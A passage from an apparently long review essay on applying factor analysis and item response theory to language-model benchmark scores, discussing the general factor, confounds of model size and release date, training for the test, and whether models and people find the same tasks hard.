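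Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, can keep too many in small samples. If 60 individuals got random scores on 44 tests, about 18 eigenvalues would be above 1 and the largest would be a little above 3. With 591 individuals and 12 tests, the largest would be only about 1.3. Real benchmark scores should produce fewer false factors than random scores, since a strong first factor leaves less variance for the others. But Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with an 85% threshold, and both can keep too many factors. Parallel analysis of the same scores would probably keep fewer than eight.

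That wouldn't necessarily make the smaller number right. Ilić and Gignac cite a simulation study in which parallel analysis got the number of factors wrong about a quarter of the time. For their own data, parallel analysis recommended a single factor, but the one-factor model fitted poorly. It scored 0.814 on an index similar to the CFI, below their target of at least 0.95.

Maimon and colleagues tested whether their eight factors were stable by removing a random 30% of the models, five times, and found nearly the same eight factors each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on a handful of models, but each reduced sample kept 70% of the original models, so patterns due to chance could easily survive. A better check is to fit the factors to older models and apply them to newer ones. When they did this with 48 earlier and 12 later models, the average squared error in reconstructing benchmark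 scores rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They still see the newer models as moving within the same set of skills, but the larger error could equally mean that the skills themselves are changing.

The eight factors are also weaker evidence against a general factor than they seem, because the analysis required them to be uncorrelated. No general factor could appear above them, and whatever all 44 benchmarks share had to be divided among the eight. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

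Some of the eight factors are also rather weak. The largest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variance of any benchmark. Another factor combines a test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing with a test on legal contracts, and Maimon and colleagues suggest that these belong together because both are fairly easy. This factor may partly reflect the difficulty of the tests.

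### The missing human groups

Ilić and Gignac based their expectations on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has about 16 broad abilities beneath the general factor. The most studied are fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension and knowledge, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed.

In the planned model, three tests measured each of four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Each ability consisted of a part due to the general factor and a part of its own. For two of the four abilities, the software estimated a negative variance for the ability's own part, which is impossible and usually means that the model is wrong for the data.

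The published correlations suggest why. Five of the 12 tests are mathematical, and they correlate at 0.64 on average both with one another and with the seven tests of language and knowledge, so they don't stand out as a separate group. (Correcting for random error, which affects the short mathematics tests most, raises these figures to about 0.75 and 0.71 respectively.) The seven language and knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.91. The reading tests correlate slightly more with the knowledge tests than with one another, which fits the single blended factor that Ilić and Gignac eventually found.

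They chose the final factor model after looking at the data. It has a general factor, the factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. They added one of these links because the software indicated that it would improve the fit. The RMSEA was 0.089, above their own limit of 0.08, though other fit indices were good. Their larger selections overlap with this one, so the factor model needs to be tested on a new set of language models.

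The blending of knowledge with reading doesn't clearly distinguish language models from people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at 0.91 after correction for random error. The lack of a separate reasoning factor could be more important, but the three tests used to look for one were weak. Two involved mathematics, and the third was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

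It can be unclear which ability a benchmark measures, as with HellaSwag. Among the 591 models, it correlates at 0.45 and 0.58 with the two other tests of "fluid reasoning", but at 0.85 on average with the reading and knowledge tests. Burnell and colleagues classed it as a test of domain knowledge, but it loaded on their comprehension factor at 0.88 and on their reasoning factor at −0.04. In the study of 60 models, it belongs to a factor for general language understanding. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which analyses 285 models, uses it to represent common-sense reasoning. A planned model can therefore fail because researchers put a test in the wrong group, even if the groups exist.

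The three factors from the 2023 study look more like human abilities, but the evidence for them is fragile. The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both far outside the usual limits. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and it gave almost the same three groups. But both analyses used the same narrow sample, in which 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

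The reasoning factor depends on even fewer models. More than three quarters of the variance in the published factor scores comes from two versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. These two scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on reasoning, and the next highest model scored 1.0. Any tasks on which these two did unusually well would tend to end up in the same factor, even if the tasks require different abilities.

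The separate factor for language modelling has better support. Across the 29 models, those trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (r = 0.44) and lower on language modelling (r = −0.50). These correlations make sense because such training pushes a model away from predicting ordinary text and towards giving useful answers. This has no obvious equivalent in people.

### Why is the general factor stronger in models?

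Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They attribute its strength mainly to lower random error in the models' scores. Many of the benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items, and models don't get tired or lose concentration.

A standard correction estimates the correlation two tests would have without random error by dividing the observed correlation by the tests' reliability, if both are equally reliable. With the reliability of 0.75 to 0.80 that Ilić and Gignac consider realistic for people, the human range of 0.45 to 0.50 becomes 0.56 to 0.67. The same correction raises the models' average from 0.73 to about 0.79. The models' better reliability therefore explains some of the gap between them and people, but probably not all of it.

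The battery is also narrower than a full intelligence test (it has no spatial tests, for example), and tests with similar content tend to correlate more strongly. Ilić and Gignac therefore compare it with the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of intelligence tests. In people, those parts correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, still below the battery's 0.73.

However, they consider random error and narrowness separately, and the two can add up. Correcting the Wechsler figures for random error gives values between 0.63 and 0.80, depending mainly on whether the reliability is 0.88, as in the test's manual, or 0.75. At the upper end of that range, people match the models. The calculation is rough, but it means that we can't yet conclude that the general factor is stronger in models than in people. Part of the apparent difference may come from comparing long, similar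 tests with short, varied ones.

The spread of ability among the models may also matter. Kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape, is about −1.6 for the scores on the two history tests. On this scale, evenly spread scores have a kurtosis of −1.2, and scores in two equal, tight clusters have a kurtosis of −2. The median on the US history test was 79%, but the average was 65% and the standard deviation was 31 points. Many models probably did little better than guessing, while many others did well.

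Two such clusters can produce a strong correlation by themselves. Suppose half the models are weak on both tests and half are strong, with the halves six standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each half. Even if the tests are unrelated within each half, they correlate at 0.90 across all the models, and the scores on each test have a kurtosis of −1.6. We can't tell from the summary figures whether this happened, but the individual scores are public, so anyone could check by computing the correlations among the stronger models alone. Differences in size and release date could have a similar effect.

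Adding spatial tests might weaken the general factor considerably. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a test in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a patterned grid. In people, matrix tests are among the best-regarded measures of fluid reasoning, which is strongly related to g. But the models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average score on 11 standard benchmarks.

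With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could still be substantial. Low scores could also hide a stronger correlation. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, got 49% of the items right, and several models were close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, where scores contain a lot of random error. A larger sample of models that can do the task would show much more clearly whether visual reasoning goes together with the other abilities.

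### Borrowing the list of human abilities

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a definition of general AI that takes its list of abilities from the CHC model. Gignac and Szodorai had already suggested a different approach, which Ilić and Gignac follow. It defines general intelligence in machines by the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among test scores, whatever the level of ability. Under this definition, a population of weak models could show general intelligence as long as the same models tended to do better on every test.

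We can use a list of abilities to check whether a single system is good at everything on it. The positive manifold is a pattern in the differences between systems, so a single system can't have one. If every model had exactly the same abilities as a capable adult, each would pass a test based on the list, but there would be no differences between them to correlate.

The CHC model can serve as a checklist even without support from factor analysis of machines. People use short-term memory and visual processing in much of their work, so it is reasonable to check whether a system meant to do the same work has them too. Ilić and Gignac's battery had no tests of these abilities or of processing speed. The checklist makes such gaps harder to overlook.

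The results give less support to the list as a description of how machine abilities divide. In people, tests of the same broad ability correlate especially strongly, so a few good tests of fluid reasoning can stand in for many others. Among the 591 models, the three tests labelled fluid reasoning correlated at an average of 0.55, below the average for the whole battery. A model's "fluid reasoning" score would therefore depend heavily on which of these tests the evaluator chose.

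The form of the test may matter too. Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 54% of matrix problems presented as text with multiple-choice answers, but only 28% of those presented as pictures. People showed the reverse pattern, averaging 43% on text and 81% on pictures, though these averages come from separate samples and the text sample had only nine people. The paper argues that both versions measure fluid reasoning because the ability doesn't depend on the material. That may fit the definition, but a single "fluid reasoning" score would hide the gap between text and pictures, which matters most to someone who wants to use GPT-5 on diagrams.

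By Wilks's theorem, when many abilities correlate strongly, the choice of positive weights for combining them into a total score hardly matters. If some are only weakly related, as visual reasoning and the standard benchmarks may be, the ranking of the models can depend a lot on the weights. We can't get these weights for machines from research on how abilities vary among people. They have to come from a judgment about which abilities matter, and readers need the separate scores to see how much the total depends on that judgment.

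### Intelligence or achievement?

Even a very strong general factor might not measure intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete new tasks, and argue that language models may mostly show "artificial achievement", or skills learned from training on similar material. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open and call their factor "artificial general ability".

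Factor analysis can't settle the question, because differences in training can also produce a general factor, just as pupils who study harder tend to get better marks in every subject.

The tests in the battery tend to measure achievement. Many items come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and the strongest loading, 0.96, is for a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics. Ilić and Gignac point out that arithmetic is often the strongest indicator of g in people too. The similarity is real, but it doesn't help much to separate intelligence from achievement, because people learn arithmetic at school.

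Psychologists had a version of this argument in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Douglas Detterman replied that IBM had built Watson specifically to answer *Jeopardy!* questions. He proposed a new battery of intelligence tests, written by experts, with two levels. At the easier level, developers could supply data and algorithms after learning about the tests. At the harder level, the system would have to use the data and algorithms it already had. He would count only success at the harder level as true intelligence.

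Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have met the harder challenge to some extent, since developers know that they shouldn't train models on the benchmarks used to evaluate them. This argument is weak because developers may not follow the rule, and a model can also learn from material that closely resembles the test without being trained on the test itself. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new problems and make mistakes that people would easily avoid.

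Newly generated problems are better evidence. The study of Raven's matrices also included a search for hidden tokens and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. A program generated both games afresh for each run, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. Across the ten models, the average score on all three kinds of test correlated at 0.86 with the average score on the standard benchmarks. Even with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97.

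Memorised benchmark questions can't easily explain a correlation of that size. But the card-sorting game is decades old, and developers can train models on puzzles of the same kind even when each puzzle is new. The models' general factor therefore seems to extend beyond the questions researchers used to measure it, though we don't yet know how far it extends to unfamiliar kinds of problem. The near-zero correlation for picture matrices is a reason for caution. The most useful next test would include many more models and several kinds of task that their developers couldn't have prepared for.

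## What produces the general factor in language models?

Psychologists have known about the general factor in people, called g, since 1904, and they still disagree about its cause. In language models, model size and the amount of training text are additional possible causes, because developers choose both and both affect nearly every score. The general factor in models could therefore have the same kind of cause as g, or it could mostly reflect these differences in size and training text.

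### Four theories of g

Charles Spearman thought that one capacity, which he compared to mental energy, contributes to performance on every mental test. Later researchers identified it with processing speed or with a particular brain network. On this view, scores on different tests correlate because people with more of this capacity do better on all of them.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any such capacity. In his example, the mind contains thousands of small, independent processes, and each test uses a random selection of them. Any two tests share some processes, so people in whom those processes work well will do better on both. If each test uses a share p of the processes and all processes count equally, two tests will correlate at about p. Tests would have to use 45% of the processes to match the correlations typical of people, and 73% to match those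 across Ilić and Gignac's 591 models. Factor analysis of such tests would find a strong general factor, with a loading of √p for each test, even though the mind in the example has no general capacity.

Han van der Maas and co-authors proposed in 2006 that abilities start out independent and then help one another grow, a theory known as mutualism. A child who reads well learns more from a history lesson, for example, and knowing some history makes other books easier to read. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit K plus a fraction M of the other ability's level:

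x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁.

If the limits are unrelated across people and vary by the same amount, the two abilities correlate at 2M / (1 + M²). An M of only 0.24 gives a correlation of 0.45.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they assume that each test uses many processes, but they give a special role to executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. Most tests require these, whatever their subject. Someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will probably get it wrong even with an excellent vocabulary, so weak executive processes lower scores on all kinds of test.

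Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap all treat g as a by-product. Researchers can apply all four theories to language models, where they lead to different predictions:

| Theory | Possible counterpart in a language model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single capacity | Skill at predicting text | Improving the capacity raises every score, in proportion to the test's loading |
| Sampling | Many small parts of the network | Disabling a few parts harms some tests and spares others |
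| Mutualism | Skills that help a model learn from later text | Correlations grow during training, and extra training in one skill raises others |
| Process overlap | Keeping track of instructions and intermediate results | Tests with many steps have the highest loadings, and correlations are strongest among weak models |

### Size, compute and shared text

Larger models generally do better, but size is only one factor in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10²² operations to train on 1 trillion tokens and 15 times as many to train on 15 trillion.

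Developers have increased the amount of training text by about that much. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) reports 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA model and roughly 15 trillion for the latest models it covers. Two models of the same size can therefore differ greatly in training compute, especially if one is newer. In that study, size and release date correlated most strongly with benchmark scores, and part of the effect of release date probably comes from the extra text.

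Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined the effect of compute within families of models. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way, such as the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They analysed 77 models from 21 families. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance and is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. A second component weighted towards mathematics and code, and a third for programming, brought the total to about 97%.

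Within a family, a model's score S on the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S = θ log C + ν.

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families, so some families get more capability from the same compute. Where compute figures were available, the line fit each family with R² > 0.9. But families usually have only three to five model sizes, and a straight line often fits so few rising points well.

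Ruan and colleagues based what they call observational scaling laws on this relation. They estimated capability from the published scores of existing models, so they did not have to train a series of models at different sizes, as an ordinary scaling law requires. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating capability to performance on a harder task. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of multi-step tasks in simulated environments.

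Comparing models within a family is close to an experiment, because the developer changes the scale and keeps most other things the same. These comparisons are good evidence that more compute causes broad improvement, and psychologists have no comparable evidence for g. But they don't show whether compute strengthens one general capacity or thousands of separate skills.

Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that comes from a shared mechanism, such as the transformer design that nearly all language models use, from one that comes from shared training text. But a feature that is the same in every model can't produce a correlation by itself, because a correlation depends on differences between models. If all the pupils in a class use the same textbook, the book doesn't explain why some do better than others, but if it covers both algebra and geometry, it may explain why the pupils who studied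 hardest are good at both. Shared text could likewise determine which skills improve together when a model learns more from it.

### What is left when size is held fixed?

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would go together among models of the same size. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 and that each correlates at 0.70 with log size. (Researchers use the logarithm because each doubling in size tends to bring a similar gain.) If size were the only thing connecting the benchmarks, they would correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. We subtract this from 0.73 and divide by the share of variance that size leaves unexplained, which is 1 − 0.70² = 0.51 for both benchmarks:

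(0.73 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.47.

Size therefore accounts for a good part of the correlation, but models of the same size that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on the other. To account for the whole correlation of 0.73, size would have to correlate with each benchmark at 0.85, the square root of 0.73. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general ability correlated with parameter count at only about 0.6.

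The remaining correlation of 0.47 may still come from a single cause that size measures imperfectly. Suppose that some mixture of compute and data quality correlates at 0.854 with each benchmark and fully explains the correlations between benchmarks. If log size correlates at 0.82 with this mixture, it will correlate at 0.70 with each benchmark, as in the example. Holding size fixed will again leave a correlation of 0.47, even though the mixture is the only common cause.

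Kearns made the adjustment with real data, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average human rater. The 19 tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The models had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters and came from a public leaderboard that stopped accepting entries in March 2025.

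Kearns used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64. For each task, he then fitted an S-shaped curve of score against log model size and correlated the models' distances from the curves. The average fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. Model size explained 52% of the variance in scores on a task about funny misspellings of names but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

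In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most strongly on it. Log size explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor is a proxy for size, though log size left more than half of its variance unexplained.

### Building size into the factor model

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, starts from an ordinary factor model, in which a task score x depends on several abilities:

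x = l₁f₁ + l₂f₂ + … + l₅f₅ + e.

Each f is a language model's level of one ability, and l and e are loadings and error as before. In ordinary factor analysis, the abilities can take whatever values best reproduce the scores. Kearns adds an equation for each ability:

f = w log n + u.

Here, n is the number of parameters, w is how fast the ability grows with log n, and u is the remainder, which allows two models of the same size to differ in ability.

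Next, he makes the relation between ability and score S-shaped. A very weak model still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and no model can score above 100%. If a is the combination of abilities that a task requires, the expected score s is

s = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(a − β)]).

The guessing rate is c, the difficulty of the task is β, and α sets the steepness of the curve. Kearns's software couldn't fit the curve and the factors together, so he solved the equation for a and replaced each score with

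a = β + (1/α) log[(s − c) / (1 − s)].

He could then fit the factors to these transformed scores with ordinary linear methods. The transformation stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. On a task with two answer options, where c = 0.5, and with α = 1, going from 75% to 80% adds 0.41 to the transformed score, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.81.

Kearns fitted the factor model with and without size, on both raw and transformed scores. He reports the following results for three of the four versions:

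| Version | RMSEA (lower is better) | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, no size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The version with transformed scores and no size fitted best, with a CFI of 0.984 compared with 0.978 when he included size. Two other criteria, AIC and BIC, measure how likely a model makes the data, with a penalty for each extra quantity it estimates. Both improved when he included size. On the transformed scores, for example, AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743. This is good evidence that size carries information about the scores.

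Kearns goes further and says that including size shows the dominant factor is illusory. The table doesn't support this, because the factor split in two when he transformed the scores, before he included size. In the full model, size also explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest factors. If all three rise with size, they will tend to correlate with one another. A general factor could then sit above them, as g sits above the broad human abilities, but Kearns didn't test for one.

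His three factors may partly reflect how hard the tasks are, because tasks that become possible at similar model sizes will correlate even if they need different skills. The first factor covers fairly simple tasks, such as counting objects, on which performance improves at small model sizes. The second includes logical deduction and sarcasm, where performance improves at larger sizes. The third consists mainly of tasks with many steps and is mostly found in the largest models.

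He also tested whether the abilities could predict scores on a new task. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models to relate the abilities to scores on the omitted task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.56 for size alone.

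The structured model predicted 12 of the 19 tasks better than the principal components did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of its average advantage comes from a single task, working out when someone was free during a day. Kearns's significance test was unpaired, although both methods predicted the same tasks. A paired test on his published prediction errors gives a p of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence.

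On every task, both methods that used a model's other test scores predicted its performance with smaller errors than size alone did. If the general factor were no more than parameter count, those other scores would add little to a prediction based on size.

### What is left when release date is removed?

Krakauer asked a similar question about time, using a table of 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025 and their scores on 14 benchmarks. Most cells are empty because early models predate many of the benchmarks and developers no longer report results on some older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across those 19, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

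He then fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and kept each model's distance from the line. Date explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. A model that was good at mathematics for its time was usually also good at programming for its time. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar drop of about 15 percentage points on a leaderboard from July 2026, and also adjusting for compute made little further difference.

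A straight line may not remove the whole trend. Krakauer's own analysis of the best scores over time found that S-shaped curves fit three of the five benchmarks better. If progress on several benchmarks sped up and slowed down together, part of that shared pattern would remain after the adjustment and make the benchmarks look more closely related.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 64% in the latest period, which has only four models. He attributes the decline to specialisation, with some developers building models that reason at length before answering and others concentrating on code or tool use.

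He rules out a time trend as the cause of the decline from 92% to 77% because models within a period come out only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, about twice as long as the later one, and scores on the competition mathematics benchmark were rising by an average of 34 percentage points a year. Progress over time could therefore have raised the earlier figure more than the later one.

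The general factor would also look weaker if the later models were closer together in ability. Suppose five benchmarks all correlate at 0.90 because of one common factor, so the first component accounts for 92% of the variance. If the spread of that factor among models halves and nothing else changes, its variance falls from 0.90 to 0.225, while the variance specific to each benchmark stays at 0.10. The correlation becomes 0.225 / 0.325 = 0.69, and the first component's share falls to 75%. This drop is close to the decline Krakauer found, but it involves no specialisation. A narrower spread is plausible because good models bunch together as they approach the maximum score on older benchmarks.

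Seven models are too few to decide between these explanations. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.90 and −0.09 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.71.

Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation comes from removing the first component and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks are then negatively correlated, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills. However, removing a component that weights all five benchmarks almost equally is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

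Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. These two pairs were also the most strongly correlated after he removed the time trend. They could be the beginnings of separate groups of abilities beneath the general factor, but parallel analysis didn't support a second factor in any of the samples he could test.

### Training for the test

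Developers know which benchmarks their models will be judged on. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a growing practice of using knowledge of the test tasks during training without using the test questions themselves. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that scores a sample of web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to pick similar documents from the whole collection.

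Training models for the kinds of tasks in a test may explain part of the effect of release date. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for differences in this training, older and newer models followed the same scaling law on the academic benchmark MMLU. Some of the apparent progress on MMLU therefore came from better preparation for the test.

Uneven preparation can create a general factor if some developers prepare their models for every benchmark and others for none, but it will weaken the correlations between benchmarks if each developer concentrates on a few of them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found evidence of this weakening. When they gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, the rankings agreed much better across benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for nearly all the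 differences in scores.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) got a similar result with a method whose initial training step needs only one example from the benchmark. Models ranked differently on two tests of mathematical word problems before the adjustment, and much more similarly afterwards. Uneven preparation seems to have hidden some of the general factor in both studies, so it can't be the main reason the factor exists.

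Training on the test questions seems to have similarly narrow effects. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), small, older models trained on nine test sets did well on those nine and much worse on a tenth left out of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro could state the vocal ranges that a hidden test would check in a music task, although the instructions didn't mention them. Leaks like this would raise scores on particular tests.

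Zhang and his co-authors also found some evidence for a single capacity. Models that were better at predicting ordinary text before the extra training tended to have higher benchmark scores afterwards. Skill at predicting text is the most natural candidate for a general capacity in language models. But models with more compute are usually better at predicting text too, so compute could be improving prediction and benchmark scores separately.

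### Is size a nuisance or the cause?

Psychologists face a version of this problem with age. If we test children between 6 and 16, scores on nearly all the tests will correlate strongly, because older children are better at almost everything. A psychologist who wants to compare children with others of the same age removes the effect of age, but a librarian deciding which children can manage a difficult book has no reason to remove it, because the older children do read better.

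Someone choosing a language model usually doesn't need to know why a large, recent model is better at everything, because the explanation doesn't change how well it performs. Zhu makes a similar point about release date, since later models have benefited from real progress in data and methods. Controlling for size or release date makes sense when we want to know what a benchmark adds to public information, or whether it can distinguish similar models.

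The adjustment for model size is harder to interpret as a test of whether models have a general capacity. If size builds a capacity that raises every score, holding size fixed would remove much of the variation in that capacity, so the general factor would shrink even though the capacity is real. The factor would also shrink if size instead improved thousands of skills separately. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 that Kearns reports is compatible with both explanations.

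Parameter count can't be the only cause of the correlation between tasks, because a correlation of 0.48 remains after adjusting for it. Krakauer's results make it unlikely that steady improvement over time is the only cause. A broader mixture of compute, data quality and training methods could still be the cause. Nobody can fully adjust for that mixture, because developers publish little about their data and often don't disclose the size of their best models.

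Spearman's theory in its simplest form, with one general capacity and otherwise unrelated skills, doesn't fit Kearns's data very well, since parallel analysis found five factors. But uneven preparation for different tasks could have produced some of those factors, and Zhang's team found almost a single factor after equalizing preparation. Thomson's theory also fits, because random sampling of many small processes produces the same pattern of correlations as a single capacity. Process overlap theory predicts weaker correlations among stronger models, which Krakauer appears to have found, but a narrower spread of ability would also weaken them.

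To separate the theories, researchers will have to change models or follow them as they learn. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) measures a model's performance on several tasks while training it on another, removes the part predicted by its progress on the training task, and checks whether the remaining variations in performance on the other tasks rise and fall together. This method could help test mutualism. Kearns suggests altering the parts of a network that seem to support an ability. Sampling theory predicts that disabling a small part would damage some skills and leave others intact, whereas damage to a single general capacity should lower every score.

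## Are the tasks that are hard for people also hard for machines?

A student who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions. Teachers and employers can make inferences like this because people largely share an order of difficulty. The questions most people fail are also the ones a given person is most likely to fail. If language models have a different order, a model's success on a task people find hard is weak evidence that it will manage one they find easier.

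Item response theory, a branch of test statistics, makes the inference precise. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability a, each item has a difficulty d, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a − d)]).

Under the Rasch model, a test-taker with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of answering an item of difficulty 2 correctly and an 88% chance on an item of difficulty 0. Only ability differs between test-takers, so the order of items from easiest to hardest is the same for all of them. Researchers estimate the difficulties from which test-takers got which items right, so the estimates describe the population that took the test. The Rasch model could fit people's answers and machines' answers well separately, even if the item difficulties were quite different for the two groups.

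The blogger Cremieux ran an informal check with Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, on 26 puzzles like Raven's matrices. Four groups of people with different amounts of training tended to get the same puzzles right. Across fifty attempts, the model's results were essentially unrelated to theirs, and correlated at −0.08 with those of another 36 volunteers. This check is inconclusive because it covered only one old model and, with 26 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.45 to 0.32. Researchers have since run larger studies on the same question.

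This question is easily confused with whether models can estimate what people find hard. A good teacher can predict which sums a seven-year-old will get wrong without getting them wrong herself. Similarly, a model might be good at judging human difficulty even if its own mistakes are nothing like people's.

### Do models fail where people fail?

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated how difficult the questions in six benchmarks are for machines. They collected answers from a public leaderboard, with more than 4,300 models on each benchmark, and fitted the Rasch model to each benchmark separately. They then compared the difficulty estimates with measures that people use to judge difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, the length of the question or answer, and the number of reasoning steps.

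Most of the rank correlations with machine difficulty were close to zero or negative. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. Even these didn't carry over to other benchmarks. The correlation for the number of steps was −0.08 in competition mathematics, and the correlation for answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

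None of these measures directly tracks how often people fail the questions. School grade mostly shows when a topic is taught, and a long answer can be easy to write. The human measures also don't consistently agree with one another, so machine difficulty couldn't have matched them all. The study is good evidence against using such measures to predict which questions models will fail, but weaker evidence that people and models fail on different questions.

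It also found that the order of difficulty is similar across models. Models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used to estimate difficulty, became steadily less accurate from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. When Kordi and co-authors trained models on one tenth of a benchmark, the models improved most on questions of similar difficulty. The improvement shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before the training.

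Human failure rates are available for the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make words of at least four letters from a set of seven, one of which must appear in every word. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used 58 puzzles with results from 10,000 solvers each. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models in 39 configurations, which varied the model and how much it could reason before answering.

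Words that people missed more often also tended to be harder for the models, but the rank correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. These figures may understate the agreement, because they come from each model's best setting, with one attempt per puzzle. If each word counts only as found or missed, the correlation can't reach 1. For a model that finds 68% of the words, as GPT-5-mini did, the maximum is about 0.81.

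Between 83% and 91% of people found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. Tuck and Verma think the models rely too heavily on typical English letter patterns. Word length also affected models far more than people. Some small models were up to 71 times less successful with long words than with short ones, while people's success fell by a factor of 1.3.

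However, people could use hints, including a list of the words' first two letters. A player who knows that a word starting with "da" is missing is much more likely to find "data". The models had no hints, which may explain some of the difference.

### Can models tell what people find hard?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave over 20 models questions from four exams, along with the correct answers, and asked them to estimate how hard each question would be for students. The average rank correlation between these estimates and the difficulties obtained from real test-takers was 0.41 for SAT mathematics, 0.30 for a Cambridge English reading test, 0.29 for SAT reading and writing, and 0.13 for the US medical licensing exam.

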